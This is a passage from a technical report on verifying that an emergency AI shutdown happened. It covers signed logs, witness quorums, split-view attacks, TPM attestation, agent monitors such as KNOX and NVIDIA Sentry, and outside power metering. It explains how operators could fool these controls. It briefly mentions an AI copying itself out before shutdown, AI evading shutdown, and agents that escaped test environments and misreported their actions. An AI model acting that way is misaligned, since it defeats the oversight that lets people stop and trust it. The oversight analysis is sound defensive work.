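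Deleting records from the end doesn't require a key. Removing the last three of the file's eight records leaves a valid chain of five. Toraman (2026) warns in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, an Internet-Draft on signed records of what AI agents do, that a hash chain reveals a deletion between two records but not one from the end. The latest records are usually the ones in dispute after an emergency.

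HaltProof can send a copy of every record to another server. If an outside party runs that server, a rewritten or shortened chain will no longer match the copy. But the feature is optional, and the operator chooses the server.

Unless the user adds `--confirm` to the command, HaltProof only lists the commands it would run, but it still writes a signed record of that plan. A verifier therefore cannot take a valid signature as proof that a shutdown took place. The name in the record may be whatever the user typed, and HaltProof does not require a quorum's approval. Its developers describe it as a tool for incident response and compliance, not an AI safety kill switch. They report that 76 tests, all of which can run without a real cluster, cover 90% of the code, and they cite no outside review.

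*COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026), another Internet-Draft, defines a "witness root" for each run of an AI agent, which is a hash covering all the files that record the run. Despite the name, no outside party has to see or sign it. An operator who alters the files can replace the root with a new one, unless the old one is already stored somewhere the operator cannot change. G recommends registering the root in an outside log.

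### Proving that a log only grows

A Merkle tree lets outsiders use a few hashes to do the same check as copying the whole log every few minutes and comparing the copies. The log operator signs the root of the tree together with the number of records. This signed statement is the log's head, which some specifications call a checkpoint.

Let the eight records be A to H, with F as the shutdown order. In the tree below, each letter in the bottom row stands for the hash of one record, and each longer name for the hash of the two entries beneath it:

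```
            ABCDEFGH
         /            \
      ABCD            EFGH
     /    \          /    \
   AB      CD      EF      GH
  /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
 A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. It works here as in the earlier example with four records, but takes one more hash. The operator supplies E, GH and ABCD. The verifier hashes the order to get F, then computes EF, EFGH and the root, which must match the root in the signed head.

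A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the shorter one unchanged. Suppose a log witness signed the head when the log had only the six records A to F. The root at that time was the combination of ABCD and EF. Now the log has eight records, and the operator supplies ABCD, EF and GH. The witness takes three steps:

1. Combine ABCD with EF. The result must equal the old root.
2. Combine EF with GH to get EFGH.
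3. Combine ABCD with EFGH. The result must equal the new root.

If the operator has replaced the order F with something else, EF is different in the new tree. Step 3 then fails if the operator supplies the old EF, and step 1 fails if it supplies the new one. The witness can run this check without seeing the records. The check also catches deletions from the end, because a witness that has signed a head for six records will not sign one for five.

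### Split views

These proofs cannot rule out a split view, in which different people are shown different logs. Suppose the company ignored the 10:00 order and stopped the servers only at 14:00. It could show the regulator a log in which record F is the order, and show a court a second log in which F is a request for maintenance at 14:00. Each log has its own tree and signed heads, so every inclusion and consistency proof will pass when the regulator and the court check the logs they were given.

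To keep showing the regulator and the court different logs, the operator has to sign two heads that cannot belong to the same log. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for the format of heads, forbids this and calls two heads inconsistent if no consistency proof can connect them. The regulator and the court will notice only if they compare their heads. The two signatures then prove that the operator cheated or lost control of its key.

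Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, faced the same problem. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes the system's purpose as letting anyone audit the organisations that issue certificates and the logs themselves. The system relied on gossip to detect split views, with outside auditors exchanging the heads they had seen and checking them after the event.

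*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) identifies two weaknesses in gossip. A reader may act on a false record before anyone has compared heads, and an attacker who controls the reader's internet connection can block the comparison. The paper proposes that the log operator collect countersignatures from independent witnesses before readers accept a head. The reader then needs only the witnesses' public keys to check everything offline.

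### How witnesses countersign

Syta and colleagues' prototype, CoSi, combines the signatures of thousands of witnesses into one. It arranges the witnesses in a tree, so that each communicates with only a few others. CoSi uses the same family of signatures as FROST and also takes two rounds to sign, but each witness adds the contributions of those below it to its own before passing the total up the tree.

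In tests of CoSi with 8,192 witnesses, a signing round took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. The largest test had 33,825 witnesses. The witnesses were programs sharing 32 laboratory machines, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds for every exchange between two witnesses. Collecting signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. CoSi also lists any missing witnesses in the signature, so the reader knows who signed and can decide whether that is enough.

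The seven witnesses in the example don't need CoSi to combine their signatures, because seven ordinary signatures take up only 448 bytes. Countersigning before publication has proved more useful than combining signatures. Syta and colleagues added countersigning to an existing Certificate Transparency log server with about 315 lines of new code, which took one person less than a week. Sigsum, a project that runs logs for signatures, later built a variant of countersigning into its design.

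A published specification, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, sets out the exchange between a log and a witness:

1. The log operator sends the witness the size of the log when the witness last signed it, a consistency proof and the new head.
2. The witness checks the log operator's signature on the head.
3. The witness compares the stated size with its own records. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on file.
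4. The witness checks the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, it checks instead that the root is the same as before.
5. The witness saves the new head and returns its own signature with the time.

A witness has to store only the latest head of each log, so one witness can easily serve many logs. The specification recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers, which matters for evidence that a court may examine many years later.

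The witness must not let two requests for the same log overlap. Suppose it last signed a head for six records, and requests for seven and eight arrive together. Both pass the checks. The witness saves the eight-record head and signs it, then saves the seven-record head over it and signs that too. Its saved head now covers only seven records. This programming error lets a cheating operator replace the eighth record and get even an honest witness to sign a second, conflicting eight-record head.

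Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* describes a simple test of whether a witness is working. The test submits the head of a log with one record and checks that the witness returns a fresh, valid signature. Because the head is always the same, the test shows that the witness is online, but not that it would refuse a rewritten log.

### How many witnesses must sign

*tlog cosignature*, the specification for the countersignatures, notes that a reader can prevent split views by demanding a quorum of countersignatures. To calculate the size of the quorum, let n be the number of witnesses, t the number of signatures a reader demands, and f the number of dishonest witnesses, who will sign anything.

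To support a split view, the log operator needs t signatures on each of two conflicting heads. That is 2t signatures from n witnesses, so at least 2t − n of the witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness signs only one of the two, because the other fails its consistency check. The deception is therefore impossible if

2t − n > f.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign at all. The log keeps working without f of them only if the others are numerous enough to form a quorum:

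t ≤ n − f.

With a threshold of t = 5 out of n = 7 witnesses, 2t − n is 3 and n − t is 2, so two dishonest witnesses can neither support a split view nor stop the log.

Three colluding witnesses can do both. Suppose witnesses 1, 2 and 3 work for the company and sign two conflicting heads. The company sends the regulator's head only to witnesses 4 and 5, and the court's only to witnesses 6 and 7. Both heads now have five valid signatures, and each of the four honest witnesses has seen a single, consistent log. But witnesses 4 and 5 will refuse every later head of the court's log, so the three colluders must keep signing both logs to sustain the deception, and anyone who sees both heads can expose them.

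Other thresholds shift the balance between the two risks:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses who still cannot split the log | Absent witnesses who still cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 of 7 | 6 | 0 |

Syta and colleagues give the same rule in its usual form: tolerating f dishonest witnesses requires 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 signatures. With more than 3,000 witnesses, a conspiracy of 1,000 would fail.

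The calculation assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. A participant on the Sigsum mailing list pointed out that if two readers trust completely separate sets of witnesses, a log operator can show each set a different tree and nobody will notice, even though every witness is honest. A partial overlap may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose the regulator demands five signatures from witnesses 1 to 7, and a foreign government demands five from witnesses 4 to 10. The lists share four witnesses, but 1 to 5 can sign one head and 6 to 10 the other, so no witness signs both. If the two lists of seven shared five witnesses, at least one would have to sign both heads.

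The participant was concerned about monitors, the people or programs that check a log for records that should not be there. A shutdown log needs them because log witnesses do not judge its records. If a thief signs an order with stolen keys, an honest quorum of witnesses will countersign the head that contains it. The real authorisers could discover the theft by watching the log for orders in their own names, but only if they see the same log as the data centre. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves open how monitors should get their heads. It says they may need more countersignatures than ordinary readers, and warns that a log operator could also deceive them by showing an old head that omits the latest records.

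### Log receipts under SCITT

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT, a general system for logging signed statements. The architecture became a proposed internet standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. SCITT is mainly for recording statements about software, such as component lists and test results, but the log service does not need to interpret what it records, so it could also record a shutdown order.

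When someone submits a signed statement, the service checks the signature against its list of trusted keys, applies its published rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a log receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline. Birkholz and colleagues give an example with eight records, where the proof for the last one consists of three hashes, as it would for record H in the tree above.

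The service also has to record its rules and its list of trusted keys in the log, so a verifier can see which keys the service accepted on the day of a shutdown, even if the company has since changed the list. But each SCITT statement carries only one signature. An order signed by three authorisers would have to go inside a statement signed by someone else, such as the issuer, and the service would only have to check the outer signature.

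Birkholz and colleagues note that signers can withhold some or all of their statements, and advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt. In the example, the cluster manager could refuse any shutdown order without a receipt, so that nobody could use a secret order.

One rule lets a service roll its log back to a point before its signing key was stolen and continue with a new key. In a shutdown log, this could remove a genuine order logged after that point. Witnesses who follow *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* would refuse the shortened log, so the service would have to start a new one openly and register the lost orders again.

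#### Two drafts that disagree about split views

Two Internet-Drafts adapt SCITT to records of what AI agents do, and they differ on how much a receipt shows. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the operator sign each record and an independent "evidence custodian" keep the log. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Emirdag writes that SCITT guarantees that nobody can show two readers different versions of the log. Toraman, more cautiously, argues that registration alone does not protect someone who checks a receipt offline. He says this protection also requires consistency proofs and someone to monitor the log, and his draft specifies neither.

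Toraman is right about what the reader can check. SCITT requires a service to keep a single version of its log, but a dishonest service could keep two and issue valid receipts from both. Under the quorum rule, a lone custodian is one witness out of one, so the log is safe from a split view only if the custodian is honest. An independent custodian is still better than having the operator keep the log, because the operator can no longer rewrite it alone. Countersignatures can be used alongside an independent custodian, and would remove the need to trust the custodian to keep a single version.

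Both drafts are at an early stage. Emirdag's was due to expire on 15 October 2026, and Toraman acknowledges that his reference software does not yet produce all the fields that SCITT requires.

### AIREP and Hard Witness

Abak, whose six facts separate a decision from its effect, has also designed a format for the records themselves. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, sorts records into three classes according to what the verifier has been able to check:

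| Class | What the verifier has checked | What a dishonest operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AIREP-Core | The record is well formed and its hashes match | Invent a complete, consistent log |
| AIREP-Authenticated | A key that the verifier accepts also signed the record | Drop the latest records |
| AIREP-Witnessed | An independent witness also signed a recent head of the log | Record false events or leave events out |

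For the highest class, the witness signs a head claim with exactly five fields: the name of the chain, the number of the latest record, its hash, the length of the chain and the time. If the claim gives a length of eight and the operator hands over five records, the verifier knows three are missing. The claim gives no information about records added later.

None of the five fields records that the witness compared the new head with the previous one, and the class needs only one accepted witness, not a quorum. A verifier worried about split views would therefore want more than AIREP-Witnessed requires.

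If the company revokes a stolen signing key, every record signed with it drops to AIREP-Core, even those signed before the theft. A date supplied by the signer cannot restore the higher class, so one stolen key could downgrade years of genuine shutdown records. An independent timestamp would show which records predate the theft, but AIREP does not use one when assigning classes. The format is experimental. Outside developers have built software that writes records in an older version and software that reads the current one, so nobody has yet shown independent programs exchanging records in the same version.

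Hard Witness combines logging with witnesses from several countries. A program in each machine's operating system records and signs events. Independent witnesses sign the head of the resulting chain, and each batch of evidence contains a link to the one before. A regulator then checks a batch on a laptop with no network connection, using only the batch and a file with the witnesses' keys. The developers are looking for a trial with government AI safety institutes.

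The developers say they checked nine properties of the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving that a protocol resists attack, and found two real errors. The properties include resistance to replay and the requirement for enough witnesses. These proofs apply to a mathematical model of the protocol, so they do not rule out mistakes in the software or show that the recorded events happened.

A company that installs Hard Witness may still be able to falsify its audit trail, although the developers also claim that it loses this ability. The recording program runs on the company's own machines, and a company that controls the operating system may be able to feed the program false events before the program signs them. The witnesses would then countersign a false record in good faith. The developers say that anyone with the code can repeat the proofs and tests in about an hour, but they provide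 the code only on request and name no outside review or completed trial.

The proposed trial would require signatures from three of five witnesses. Any two groups of three would share at least one witness (2 × 3 − 5 = 1), so one dishonest witness would be enough to support a split view. Requiring four signatures would tolerate two dishonest witnesses, but the log would stop if two witnesses went offline.

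### Who counts as an independent witness

The quorum rule tolerates two dishonest witnesses out of seven, but it cannot show whether two witnesses are controlled by the same person. Abak requires a witness and an operator to have different identities and different keys. He also requires the verifier to have accepted the witness as independent, because one person can easily hold several keys. Syta and colleagues restrict who can become a witness for the same reason, since an attacker could otherwise register enough false witnesses to meet the threshold.

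Shared ownership is the easiest link between witnesses to overlook. If three of the seven witnesses are subsidiaries of the company's cloud provider, one manager can instruct all three. Witnesses that store their keys with the same hosting firm are also linked, because one dishonest administrator there could copy all their keys.

Witnesses in the same country may all have to obey the same court or ministry. Syta and colleagues suggest grouping witnesses by region and requiring a minimum number of signatures from each region and a minimum number of regions. Suppose three regions have three witnesses each, and a reader demands two signatures from every region. A government that controls all three witnesses in its own region could not support a split view, because at least one witness in each of the other regions would also have to be dishonest. But it could stop the log by ordering two of its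 witnesses not to sign.

Shared software can defeat all of these precautions. If three of the seven witnesses run a program with the overlapping-request error described earlier, the company can get conflicting signatures from all three without bribing anyone. If courts and several governments rely on a log, it would be reasonable to require that no single program, owner, hosting firm or country account for more than two of the seven witnesses.

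### When the order was signed

A countersigned log also limits backdating. If at 10:03 five witnesses countersigned a head containing the order, the order existed by then. A thief cannot insert a backdated order into an earlier day's log.

An order's first appearance in the log gives only the latest time it could have been signed. To establish the earliest time, the authorisers can include something in the order that nobody could have predicted, such as the newest head of the log. If the order contains a head from 09:58 and first appears in the log at 10:03, the authorisers signed it between those times.

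The recorded time is only as reliable as the clocks used to check it. In CoSi, the log operator proposes a time, and each witness refuses to sign if that time is too far from its own clock. Syta and colleagues suggest this for rough times, to rule out errors of hours or days. An attacker with the operator's key can still shift the time within the margin the witnesses allow. A ten-minute margin would be too wide if the company needs to show that the 10:00 order, and not a power failure at 09:55, stopped the servers.

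In *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, each witness instead adds a time from its own clock. With five signatures and at most two dishonest witnesses, the verifier can use the median time. At least one honest witness gave that time or an earlier one, and at least one gave that time or a later one, so the median always falls within the range of times the honest witnesses gave.

These times apply to the log, not to the events it describes. Birkholz and colleagues warn against assuming that statements enter a log in the order their authors signed them. The company's report that the servers have stopped could enter the log before the order to stop them if the issuer is slow to submit it.

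### Whether a shutdown should wait for the witnesses

The cluster manager could refuse any order until five of the seven witnesses have countersigned the log head that contains it. This would prevent secret orders, because a thief who stole three authorisers' keys could use them only by entering the forged order in a log that others read.

The wait for countersignatures would usually be short, and even ten seconds would make little difference to most shutdowns. CoSi took about two seconds with thousands of witnesses. In 2024 a participant on the Sigsum mailing list described a plan to accept delays of 5 to 10 seconds while the log collects as many countersignatures as it can in each round.

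The greater danger is that the countersignatures never arrive. If each witness answers in time with probability 0.95, at least five of seven do so with probability 0.996. Multiplying this by the 0.991 chance of reaching three authorisers gives about 0.987, so the chance that a shutdown fails rises from 0.9% to 1.3%. Someone who wants the servers to keep running could also block every shutdown by cutting the data centre's connection to the witnesses, since no order would then count as valid.

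If the company stops the servers before it logs the order, nobody outside can block the shutdown. But the company might then log the order late, or leave it out if the shutdown proves embarrassing. It could reduce this risk by configuring the cluster manager to block restarts until a quorum of witnesses has countersigned a log head containing the order. The company would then have a strong reason to log the order promptly, unless it never meant to restart the servers.

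Syta and colleagues describe a similar compromise for software updates. A device could require countersignatures from half of the witnesses before it installs an update automatically, but few or none if its owner unlocks it and starts the update by hand. They also suggest that when a check is slow, witnesses could sign once to confirm that they have seen a statement and again to confirm that they have checked it, if they finish in time.

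For an emergency shutdown, it seems best to send the order to the cluster manager and the log at the same time, stop the servers without waiting for the countersignatures, and require them before a restart. Waiting makes more sense when a forged order could do serious harm, such as by shutting down a service that hospitals depend on.

A public log can also warn the wrong people. If the order becomes readable ten seconds before the servers stop, an intruder, or an AI system that can read the log, has ten seconds to copy itself elsewhere. SCITT allows a statement to contain only a hash of the sensitive content, so the company could log a hash of the order combined with a long random number and publish the order itself once the servers have stopped. Until then, authorisers watching the log for forged orders would see a new record but couldn't tell whether it used their names.

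## Evidence from the machines being stopped

A server needs a working processor and a key to sign a message, so it cannot sign a statement that it has no power. A message signed by a server at 10:10 shows that at least part of the server was still running then. The machines can supply evidence about the time before they stopped and the time after a restart, and some contain a small component that stays on in between, but the verifier has to infer the rest.

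### What the machines can sign

At 10:01 the cluster manager can sign an order receipt containing the hash of the shutdown order and the time. The receipt shows that the order reached a program holding the manager's key, which is the fourth of Abak's six facts. It doesn't show that any job stopped, because an honest manager could sign it and then crash a second later, before stopping any jobs.

A last report before stopping can give more detail. Each server could end its jobs, check that its eight accelerators are idle, sign a report of this together with the hash of the shutdown order, and only then switch itself off. The report would cover every step except the last. That step can fail without anyone intending it, for example when a program hangs and the server stays on for days. The server also has to send the report before it loses power. Waiting for an acknowledgement could delay the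 shutdown if the network is broken, so it would be sensible to wait, say, ten seconds and then switch off regardless.

Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that runs on standby power and can switch the main machine on and off. HaltProof's IPMI commands go to this controller. Because it stays on, it can report at 10:10 that the main power is off. But a faulty sensor could produce the same report for a running server, and so could an inventory error that lists server 41's controller as server 14's.

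A verifier should also check what the signature on such a report covers. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the network switches in the company's GB200 systems, where several components have their own signing keys. A dedicated security chip signs a hash of the management controller's firmware. A verifier could use this to confirm that the controller holds genuine firmware, but the signed measurement does not include a reading of "power off". The controller also collects the other components' measurements and passes them on through its own network port. It could withhold them but could not alter them without invalidating their signatures.

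Signed heartbeats are short, numbered messages that a server sends at regular intervals. If a server sends one every minute and the last arrives at 10:04, the verifier has good evidence that the server was running at 10:04 but very little about whether it was running at 10:05. A shutdown stops the messages, but so does a cut cable, a crashed heartbeat program or an expired key. A dishonest operator can also stop them by ending the heartbeat program while the accelerators keep computing.

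Servers sometimes fall silent by chance. Suppose that 1% of heartbeats go missing, independently of one another, and the verifier reacts to three missing in a row. The chance of losing any particular three is one in a million, but each server sends 1,440 heartbeats a day, so 100 servers would cause a false alarm about once a week. Chance cannot explain all 100 servers falling silent in the same minute, but the failure of one shared network connection could. Silence would be better evidence of a shutdown if the accelerators could not compute without exchanging such messages, as with chips that stop without a licence.

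After a restart, a server can sign reports again, and a counter in its security chip can show that it has restarted since its last report. A routine reboot for a software update also raises this counter but may keep the machine off for only a minute. To tell a shutdown from a routine reboot, the verifier needs to know more about what the chip signs.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, hardware signs a report of a machine's software and state. The IETF describes the general arrangement in RFC 9334, Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS), and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) explains its roles. The machine, called the attester, produces evidence, such as signed hashes of the software it has loaded. A second party compares this evidence with reference values (hashes of approved software) and with the manufacturer's statements about the device and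 its keys. A relying party then acts on the result.

RATS calls the second party the Verifier. Sokolov also uses the word "appraiser", which is less confusing here because the verifier of a shutdown must also weigh many other kinds of evidence. A regulator could run the appraisal software itself or rely on another organisation's results.

The appraiser sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the attester must include it in the signed reply. Otherwise the operator could save a good report on Monday and present it on Friday. RATS also allows timestamps from synchronised clocks, and epoch identifiers, which are values sent to many machines at intervals for inclusion in their reports. These alternatives matter in an emergency, when there may be nobody available at 10:04 to send nonces to 100 servers. The servers could instead include the newest countersigned head of the shutdown log,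 just as the authorisers can include it in the order.

Many servers produce their evidence with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and the TPM adds the hash to a register:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new component's hash).

Software cannot set these boot registers to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on exactly which components the server loaded and in what order. A TPM quote is a signed statement about the registers. These are its most useful fields:

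| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Qualifying data | The nonce, or another value supplied with the request |
| Registers | A list of the selected registers and one hash of their combined values |
| Clock | The number of milliseconds for which the TPM has had power |
| Counters | How often the TPM has been through a full reset, and how often it has resumed from a saved state |
| Safe flag | Whether the clock might be repeating readings it gave before a sudden power loss |
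| Firmware version | The version of the TPM's own software |

The quote contains only a hash of the register values, so the server has to send a separate list of the components it loaded. The appraiser recomputes the hash from that list and checks that it matches the signed one.

NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators produce a similar report in confidential-computing mode, in which the hardware shields a model and its data from the server's administrators. The accelerator signs the nonce together with measurements of its firmware and settings, and the appraiser compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. NVIDIA claims models run in this mode at up to 98% of normal speed, so performance seems a weak reason to leave it off.

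Neither report covers what the software did after it loaded. Starting a copy of the model by hand does not change the boot measurements, so the four servers that the cluster manager missed in the earlier example could have passed attestation. An intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software also leaves the boot measurements unchanged.

### What the TPM's clock can show

The clock in a TPM quote offers a way to tell a long shutdown from a quick reboot. Suppose the verifier requests quotes from server 14 at 10:00 and 16:00, with a fresh nonce each time. Six hours have passed on the verifier's own clock, but the TPM's clock has advanced by only half an hour:

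6 hours − 0.5 hours = 5.5 hours.

The TPM was therefore without power for about five and a half hours. This conclusion is the report's own inference from how the clock works, not a published test result, and it depends on several conditions.

The two quotes alone do not show when the half hour of running time fell. A TPM can also sign the time since it last started. If that time is 25 minutes at 16:00, the TPM started at 15:35. The other five minutes must have come before the shutdown, so the machine lost power at 10:05, which fits the company's account.

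These figures assume an orderly shutdown. A TPM saves its clock to permanent memory at intervals, which TPM 2.0 allows to be as long as about 70 minutes. After a sudden power cut, the clock continues from the last saved value, so it can lose that much running time. In the example, an advance of half an hour could then represent as much as 100 minutes of running, and the verifier could be sure of only 4 hours and 20 minutes without power. Operators may well cut the power suddenly in an emergency, so the lower figure is safer to use.

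The reset counter puts an upper limit on how often this can have happened. If the operator cut the power five times, each time just before the clock was due to save, the server could have run for almost the whole six hours while the clock advanced by only half an hour, but the counter would have risen by five. If the counter has risen by one, the clock can have lost at most 70 minutes. The verifier should compare quotes signed with the same key, because a TPM may disguise its counters by adding a fixed number that differs from key to key.

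An operator who clears the TPM can defeat the comparison. Clearing resets the clock and the counters to zero, and the operator can then use a privileged command to move the clock forward to a convenient value. The verifier can guard against this by requiring both quotes to come from a signing key that clearing destroys. The TPM must also be a physical chip with a manufacturer's certificate, because the operator can give an emulated TPM any clock reading.

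Even a correct reading shows only that the TPM had no power, and the rest of the server may have a different supply:

- If the TPM runs on standby power, its clock keeps advancing while the processors are off. An honest company would then seem not to have shut the server down.
- If the accelerators sit in a separate chassis with their own power supply, they could keep computing for another server while the TPM in server 14 is off.
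- If the TPM is a plug-in module, someone could remove it, run the server without it and put it back before 16:00.

The verifier therefore needs wiring diagrams or an inspection as well as the quotes. The method also works only for servers that someone switches on again. If the order requires the servers to stay off for a month, the verifier must wait a month for the second quote. The company could shorten the wait by starting each server briefly under supervision, with its accelerators disconnected.

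### Linking a record to the machine that wrote it

Sokolov proposes combining a TPM quote with a signed record of an order, because neither alone shows both the order and the state of the machine that recorded it. He starts with an "action evidence package", a signed record of what an AI agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The software under suspicion writes every field of this record, so a company could replace the software and still produce a well-formed record with a valid signature.

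To tie the record to the quote, the server hashes the outcome in the record together with a fresh nonce and puts the result in the quote's qualifying data. In a shutdown, the record could be the cluster manager's report that it applied the order to 100 servers. If the manager had recorded only ten, the company could not later change the number to 100 and still have the record match the original quote.

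Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved state and fresh nonce | Attested |
| A changed measurement in the register that stood for the AI model | Contested |
| An old quote presented in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome attached to a genuine quote | Rejected |

Sokolov gives a separate verdict on whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. He considers "Authorised, Contested" the most interesting failure, where the record looks right but the machine was not in the state the operator claimed. For example, a shutdown order might carry three valid signatures and the manager might report success, but the manager was running altered software that skipped certain servers.

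The experiment shows that the parts work together. It used a TPM emulated in software on one workstation, an invented record and a simplified appraiser, and Sokolov says it provides no hardware-backed guarantee. He tested only authorised actions, so six of the nine possible pairs of verdicts were not tested. To use the method in a real shutdown, the company would need to include the cluster manager in the measurements, because an ordinary boot measurement may not cover software loaded after the operating system.

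### KNOX and attested stop conditions

An AI agent can stop acting while the environment around it stays on and signs a record of the stop. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype that does this, built for regulators who want to test AI agents before release. It runs inside trusted execution environments. The processor isolates these areas from the rest of the machine, including its operating system, and can produce attestation reports for them. The prototype uses Intel's TDX technology and an NVIDIA H100 accelerator.

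Before the agent starts, a planning model lists the actions it expects the agent to take, and KNOX adds the rules and stop conditions that apply. A monitor then checks each action before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocks the action and records an interrupt event if a time limit has passed, the agent has used too many resources, or an outside stop signal has arrived. The record is a hash chain, with a further hash covering its branches when several agents work in parallel. A single hardware attestation covers the whole record, so several regulators can check the same copy without trusting one another or the company.

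The monitor made the right decision in all 400 test cases, half of which should have been interrupted. A fixed rule would be expected to do this, and the agents' tools returned only placeholder responses, so the timings are more informative. With only the stop check active, building and attesting the record took 18 to 27 milliseconds, while the agents' own work took 2.8 to 77 seconds. The overhead stayed below 0.7% even with the most agents running in parallel. This excludes the overhead of running in a trusted environment at all, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

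KNOX keeps its record in memory during a run, which is a drawback for emergency shutdowns. A crash, a memory shortage or a pause by the operator discards the whole record, including any attestations produced so far. Cutting the power to stop an agent would therefore destroy the evidence of the stop, and an accidental crash would look the same afterwards. If a partial record survives without a hardware attestation, KNOX treats it as an unfinished run. The verifier can check that its hashes are consistent, but anyone can calculate consistent hashes for an invented record.

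A company could avoid much of this loss by stopping the agent in two stages. It would first send the stop signal and give KNOX a few seconds to sign the interrupt event and send the signed record to an outside log. It would then cut the power whether or not the record had arrived.

An interrupt event also records less than a complete shutdown. When several agents work together, only the affected one stops, and the others run to completion. The event shows that the monitor blocked an agent's next action, but the accelerators may still be running someone else's work. To connect the event to the authorisers' order, the verifier would also need the order's hash in the record.

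The monitor also cannot observe what happens inside a tool that is already running. In 100 tests of unauthorised requests to the operating system, the monitor alone prevented 74%, and adding operating-system restrictions prevented the rest. But Intel's attestation does not directly confirm that those restrictions were in place, a gap that Duddu and colleagues leave for future work.

### NVIDIA Sentry

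KNOX places its monitor inside the machine that runs the agent, while NVIDIA Sentry places its monitor on separate hardware. In September 2026, when NVIDIA introduced the platform that includes Sentry, it referred to recent incidents in which agents had broken out of test environments, and noted that some of the agents had misreported what they did (NVIDIA, 2026).

Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a network processor with its own computing power and memory. In NVIDIA's design, the agents run on ordinary processors and can reach the AI model only through the BlueField-4. NVIDIA (2026) explained in an October technical post that Sentry inspects the traffic between agent and model, examines the memory in which the agent runs, and enforces the operator's rules without relying on the agent's own reports. NVIDIA claims that this monitoring continues even if an attacker takes over the main machine.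 Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports the company's claim that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area.

The records matter more to a verifier than the speed. In the technical post, NVIDIA promises "tamper-evident traceability" of agent activity. According to a summary at the top, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated and possibly incomplete, the BlueField-4 preserves attested telemetry and tamper-evident records for investigations. If the processor signs those records with a key that the main machine cannot reach, an agent that took over the main machine could not rewrite them. That would improve on logs kept by the machine under suspicion. A verifier would still have to find out which events Sentry records, who holds the signing keys and whether outsiders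 can obtain the records.

Cutting the path between an agent and its model stops the agent from using the model, but the model may keep serving other users. A record of the cut could therefore support a claim that the company stopped a particular agent, but it would be weak evidence that 800 accelerators had stopped computing.

Sentry is not an independent observer either. It enforces the isolation of an agent itself, so its record is a report of its own action. The operator sets the rules Sentry enforces, and NVIDIA supplies both the monitored machines and the monitor, as Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out. Sentry could help an honest operator prove what happened during an outside attack, but gives less protection against a dishonest operator.

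NVIDIA announced on 21 October that the design was available. Sentry needs supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), so a company with older servers could not add it just by installing software.

### When the operator owns the hardware

All of these methods assume that nobody can extract the chips' signing keys or alter what the chips measure. Sokolov acknowledges that attestation shifts the need for trust to the hardware's manufacturer and the appraiser. The operator also matters, because it possesses the machines.

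Researchers have recently shown that someone with physical access to a server can extract secrets from its trusted execution environments by interfering with the memory hardware. Intel and AMD have responded that their protections are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Duddu and colleagues also exclude physical access from KNOX's threat model and accept that its guarantees will apply only once manufacturers have built defences against these memory attacks.

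An exclusion like this is reasonable when the attacker can reach the server only over the internet. It is much harder to accept when the suspect is the data centre's owner, whose engineers can open the machines in private and take as long as they like. If they extracted an attestation key, they could sign false reports that approved software had run or that an interrupt had happened. The signatures would be valid, and the manufacturer could not revoke the key until it learned of the theft.

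Machine evidence is most convincing when the likely attacker has no physical access, such as a remote intruder or an AI system trying to avoid shutdown. It is also stronger when a company rents its servers, because the company would need the data centre owner's help to tamper with them. If the operator also owns the building, tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections would make an attack harder to hide. The verifier would still want some evidence that does not depend on keys inside the operator's machines, such as readings from a power meter that someone else controls.

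## Evidence from outside the machines

Computing uses electricity and gives off heat, and an independent observer can measure both with instruments that share no chips, software or keys with the operator's servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists an "emergency chip shutdown" among the ways a country could show that it is not training a forbidden model. The operator disconnects the data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Outsiders then confirm the shutdown using the site's power draw, what they know of its generators, and possibly thermal imaging. If only some servers have to stop, the operator unplugs those, and cameras or inspectors confirm it.

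Scher and Thiergart sketch the idea without reporting a trial. The instruments differ in what they measure and in how easily other equipment misleads them:

| Evidence | What it measures | Who could hold it | Effect of idle or non-AI equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the power supply | Electricity entering the site or circuit | Grid company, regulator or independent observer | Can hide a few working servers |
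| Generator and battery meters | Electricity made or stored on site | Independent observer | Generators may be running for lights and pumps |
| Cooling-water sensors | Heat leaving the hall | Independent observer | Adds heat of its own |
| Thermal camera in the hall | Which servers are warm | Independent observer | An idle server is warm too |
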